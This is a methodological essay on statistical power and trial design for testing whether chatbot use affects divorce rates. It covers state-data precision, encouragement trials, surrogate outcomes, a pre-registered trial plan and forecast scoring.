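Bloom preferred to test only for an effect in the intended direction, which lowers the multiplier to 2.49 and cuts the required sample by about a fifth. That makes sense for a job-training scheme that officials will close unless it raises earnings. It would be a poor choice here, because chatbots could plausibly raise or lower the divorce rate.

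The minimum detectable effect refers to the true effect, not the estimate, and MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains how people often confuse the two. Any estimate above 1.96 standard errors is significant, so an estimate can be significant at only 70 per cent of the minimum detectable effect. For example, Zhao and colleagues estimated that loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations among people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks, with a p-value of 0.028, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.13.

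### What state data can detect

Research on divorce laws shows roughly how precise American state data can be. The table uses four standard errors for the effect of unilateral divorce in a law's first two years. The last column gives the smallest difference in exposure between two groups of states that would produce a detectable gap, assuming that exposure raises a couple's hazard of divorce by 20 per cent and that the crude divorce rate is 2.3. It is the minimum detectable effect divided by 2.3 × 0.20.

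| How the standard error was calculated | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Difference in exposure needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and Abraham's method, clustered by state | 0.072 | 0.20 | 44 points |
| Wolfers's regression, treating years as independent | 0.085 | 0.24 | 52 points |
| Wolfers's regression, allowing for links over time and between states | 0.148 | 0.41 | 90 points |
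| Wolfers's regression, clustered by state | 0.189 | 0.53 | Over 100 points, which is impossible |

The first figure comes from Kim and the last two from *Standard Errors for Panel Data Models with Unknown Clusters* (2019), which re-estimated Wolfers's regression for 48 states. Clustering by state allows for the correlation between one year and the next.

Kim's standard error is small in the early years partly because the method compares each state with its own last year before the law. That year is a good baseline at first but a worse one later, and by year 15 the standard error has tripled to 0.215. The early standard error is probably too small, because the four years in which only one state adopted the law seem to add no uncertainty.

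Even 44 points is far more than any available comparison offers. Denmark and Romania differ by 30 points in the share of people who use generative AI for anything, and relationship advice is a small part of that use. The required difference would be smaller if random variation has shrunk along with the divorce rate, which averaged 3.9 in Wolfers's data. Scaling Kim's standard error down in proportion reduces the 44 points to 26, which is still too large a difference to find in any available comparison.

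Waiting for more data would not solve the problem. To detect a gap of 0.023 instead of 0.20, the standard error would have to shrink by a factor of almost nine. If every year were independent, that would take 77 times as much data, or about 150 years instead of two. But if the random variation in a state's divorce rate had a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, averaging ten years instead of two would reduce the standard error by only about 12 per cent.

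Better statistical methods help somewhat. In Chaudhuri's comparison, one method's confidence interval was up to 83 per cent longer than another's. Where the gap was that large, switching to the more precise method would shorten the interval as much as collecting 3.3 times as many independent observations. However, the intervals from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method were already within 7 per cent of Chaudhuri's, so there may be little more to gain.

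Estimates from these studies are imprecise because divorce rates rise and fall for reasons specific to each state, and counting more couples in the same states doesn't reduce that variation. If chance variation in the yearly count of American divorces were the only source of error, a before-and-after comparison between two halves of the country could detect a gap of 0.8 per cent within a year.

A study with too little power can also mislead when its result is significant. If the true gap is 0.023 and the standard error is 0.072, only about 6 per cent of studies will get a significant result. Their estimates will be at least 0.14 in either direction, about six times the true gap, and nearly a fifth of them will have the wrong sign.

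### Following couples instead of states

Randomly assigning individual couples removes the problem of local shocks, because couples in both arms of the trial live in the same places. The number of couples needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of divorce in the two arms. To tell a yearly hazard of 1.5 per cent from one of 1.8 per cent, a rise of a fifth, researchers need

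*n* = 7.84 × 0.03245 ÷ 0.003² ≈ 28,000 couples per arm

With 28,000 couples, researchers would expect 420 divorces in one arm and 504 in the other. The difference of 84 is about 2.8 times its standard error of 30. The whole trial would need about 90 times as many couples as Zhao and colleagues had participants.

Interviewing both spouses would not reduce the number of couples. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomised trials, shows how to adjust a sample when people belong to groups with similar outcomes. The sample has to grow by a factor of

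1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of people in each group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between groups. Spouses always have the same divorce outcome, so the ICC is 1 and the factor is 2. In other words, 56,000 spouses count as 28,000 couples. The same formula shows why assigning whole towns is expensive. With 1,000 couples per town, an ICC of only 0.001 doubles the required sample.

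### Offering a chatbot at random

Researchers can't make couples discuss their marriage with a chatbot or stop them from doing so for years. They can run an encouragement trial instead, which promotes chatbot use to a random half of the participants and leaves everyone free to decide. J-PAL gives the minimum detectable effect for such a trial as

2.8 × standard error ÷ (*c* − *s*)

Here *c* is the share of the encouraged group who use the chatbot, and *s* now stands for the share of the other group who use it anyway. The required sample grows with the square of 1 ÷ (*c* − *s*), so it is four times as large if the offer changes the behaviour of half the participants and about sixteen times as large if it changes that of a quarter. In the second case, the difference in divorce between the arms shrinks from 0.3 percentage points to 0.075, and

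*n* = 7.84 × 0.03028 ÷ 0.00075² ≈ 420,000 couples per arm

As with any instrumental variable, dividing the difference in divorce by the difference in use gives the effect of use:

0.075 ÷ 0.25 = 0.3 percentage points

This is the effect on couples who use the chatbot because of the offer. Couples who would have used it anyway, and couples who never would, behave the same way in both arms and add only noise. The trial therefore provides little evidence about spouses who are already attached to an AI companion, the group the lawyers describe. The calculation also requires that the offer affect marriages only through chatbot use and not deter anyone who would otherwise have used a chatbot. An invitation that mentions marital problems could violate the first condition by starting a quarrel.

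*Optimal Screening in Experiments with Partial Compliance* (Carter, Delavande and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing everyone whose chatbot use the trial would not change leaves the estimated effect the same and gives the trial as much power as possible. Nobody can identify these people exactly, but a questionnaire could exclude couples who already consult a chatbot every week or say they never will. The World Bank's blog Development Impact suggests similar remedies, including advertising to raise take-up and measuring each participant more often.

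Raising take-up helps less if the effect varies between people, as another Development Impact post discusses. If heavier promotion doubles take-up from a quarter to a half, but the extra couples are happy ones whom a chatbot does not affect, the difference in divorce between the arms stays at 0.075 points and the trial gains no power.

The table compares several designs, all for a hazard that rises by a fifth:

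| Design | Couples per arm |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone follows the assignment, one year | 28,000 |
| The offer changes the use of half, one year | 108,000 |
| The offer changes the use of a quarter, one year | 420,000 |
| The offer changes the use of a quarter, five years | 88,000 |
| Troubled couples (8 per cent divorce each year), the offer changes the use of a quarter, one year | 74,000 |

Longer trials need fewer couples because a larger share of them divorce during the trial. But over five years many couples in the comparison arm would start using chatbots too, which would reduce *c* − *s*, and the chatbots would change. Recruiting troubled couples also reduces the number needed, because they divorce more often, though the result might not apply to other couples.

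A population register makes the comparison arm almost free, because researchers can follow couples without contacting them. If that arm were extremely large, the one-year trial in which a quarter of couples respond would need about 216,000 offers.

### Outcomes that change sooner

Separation happens earlier than divorce but not much more often, so a trial that measures it needs about as many couples but finishes sooner. Quarrels and thoughts of leaving are far more common. If 10 per cent of married people seriously consider leaving in a given year and a chatbot raises that to 12 per cent, a trial needs about 3,800 couples per arm to detect the difference. Detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in a score, such as the level of conflict, takes about 1,600 couples per arm, or 800 if the couples' scores before the trial explain half of the variation in their later scores.

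Such a measure is a surrogate outcome if researchers use it in place of the outcome they care about. A measure can predict divorce and still be a poor surrogate for it. Suppose that 8 per cent of couples in which someone has considered leaving divorce each year, compared with 0.7 per cent of other couples. If the share who have considered leaving rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the overall annual divorce rate should rise from 1.43 to 1.58 per cent, an increase of about a tenth. But if the additional couples only considered leaving because a chatbot raised the subject, and soon forgot about it, they may divorce no more often than other couples, in which case the surrogate would show harm when there was none.

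A good surrogate has to capture the chatbot's whole effect on divorce. Among couples with the same conflict score, those offered the chatbot should later divorce as often as those who were not. The conflict score would fail this test if the chatbot made legal help cheaper, because that could increase divorce without changing conflict. It would also fail if the chatbot made couples argue more openly and then settle their differences.

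Testing whether reduced conflict can substitute for divorce as an outcome requires more than one trial that measures both. Researchers could link participants in earlier randomised trials of couples' counselling to divorce records, and check whether the programmes that reduced conflict most also prevented the most divorces. Even a substitute outcome that worked for counselling might fail for chatbots if they affect couples differently. Separation is the safest substitute because nearly every divorce follows a separation, but some separated couples reconcile, and easier paperwork could change how many go on to divorce.

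### A test with its rules fixed in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can find an effect by chance. If chatbots do nothing and researchers run 20 independent tests, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5 per cent level. The divorce-law studies show how many choices researchers have, including whether to weight by population and whether to measure effects in points or per cent. Pre-registration removes this freedom by having researchers publish their plan before they collect the results. Zhao and colleagues, for example, named loneliness in advance as a main outcome and corrected their results on social behaviour for the number of outcomes they tested.

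A plan for a trial of chatbots and marriage could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Population | 200,000 married couples in the Nordic countries, aged 25 to 59 and living together, in which neither partner has discussed the relationship with a chatbot |
| Offer | In January 2028, a random half receive a guide to discussing a relationship with a general assistant, and monthly reminders for a year. The other half receive a relationship guide that does not mention AI |
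| Exposure | Whether either partner discusses the relationship with any chatbot, measured in a random sample from each arm |
| Main outcome | Divorce, legal separation or six months at different addresses, from the population registers |
| Dates | Outcomes up to 31 December 2032, results by 31 December 2033 |
| Smallest effect that matters | 1.5 percentage points over five years |

The trial includes the second guide because reading any advice about relationships could affect a marriage. The plan should also state when an outside committee would stop the trial for harming participants.

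If 7.3 per cent of couples separate within five years without the offer, and the offer changes AI use in a quarter of couples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on that quarter would extend about 0.9 percentage points either side of the estimate. The smallest effect that matters is 1.5 points, about a fifth of the 7.3 per cent risk. If AI use in the comparison arm catches up after two years, the trial will measure the effect of starting earlier, so the plan should require researchers to measure exposure every year.

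Each channel predicts a different pattern, which the researchers should also write down beforehand:

| Channel | Separations | Time from separation to divorce | Quarrels that end in an apology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided advice | More | No change | Fewer |
| Help with making up | Fewer | No change | More |
| An AI companion replaces the partner | More | No change | No clear prediction |
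| Partners ask each other for less | More, after some years | No change | No clear prediction |
| Cheaper legal help | Little change | Shorter | No change |

The trial can't test whether AI changes how single people find partners, because all participants are married. It is also a weak test of AI companions, because the offer promotes a general assistant.

The last part of the plan says what each result would mean for the two simplest claims:

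| 95 per cent interval for the effect | "AI raises divorce" | "AI has no effect" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely above zero | Supported | Rejected |
| Entirely below zero | Rejected | Rejected |
| Includes zero and stays within 1.5 points of it | Rejected for any rise of 1.5 points or more | Not rejected, but any effect is small |
| Includes zero and extends further | Undecided | Undecided |

An interval entirely below zero would count against both the claim that chatbots have no effect and the claim that they end marriages that would otherwise have lasted, because it would mean that the chatbots kept couples together. The researchers should also report the effect year by year, since a rise in the first two years that disappears by the fifth would also count against both claims.

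### Turning the lawyers' forecast into a question

A prediction of a "boom" can be checked only once someone specifies how large it must be, where and by when. For example, a forecaster could ask whether the American refined divorce rate for 2027, calculated from the American Community Survey, will be at least 15.6 per 1,000 married women. That is 10 per cent above the rate for 2024, a rise several times larger than the survey's margin of error. The forecast would be settled on 31 December 2028, after the survey's usual autumn release, and would be void if the Census Bureau had dropped the survey's divorce question.

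A version for England and Wales would resolve sooner. The question could be whether divorce applications there will reach 120,103 in 2027, which is 10 per cent more than in 2025. The Ministry of Justice should have published the figure by the end of March 2028.

Forecasters would give a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, is

(probability given − outcome)²

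where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If no boom comes, a lawyer who gave it an 80 per cent chance scores 0.64, a sceptic who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.01, and someone who said 50 per cent scores 0.25. One question can't show who forecasts well, since a sensible forecaster will sometimes be unlucky, so it would be better to ask the same people about several countries and years.

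The answers to these questions will show whether divorce rose, but not whether chatbots caused the rise. A fall in house prices could let unhappy couples afford two homes, which could make the lawyers seem right even if chatbots had no effect. Forecasters could therefore also give the probability that the trial's interval will be entirely above zero, since that depends much more directly on how chatbots affect marriages.

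### Why a null result needs its interval

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to find it. Only the confidence interval distinguishes the two. When Wolfers found no significant effect in census data, he rightly pointed out that the confidence interval included the small increase in the yearly divorce counts.

Suppose a study compares two groups of states with a five-point difference in exposure and estimates an effect of zero, with the clustered standard error of 0.189. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.37 to +0.37 divorces per 1,000 people, or 16 per cent of the crude rate in either direction. Dividing 16 per cent by the five-point difference gives a 320 per cent change in exposed couples' hazard of divorce. The result would therefore be consistent with chatbots having quadrupled those couples' risk of divorce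 or having prevented all their divorces. An estimate of zero from the trial would be far more informative, because its interval would exclude any change of more than about an eighth in the five-year risk of parting among couples whose use the offer changed.
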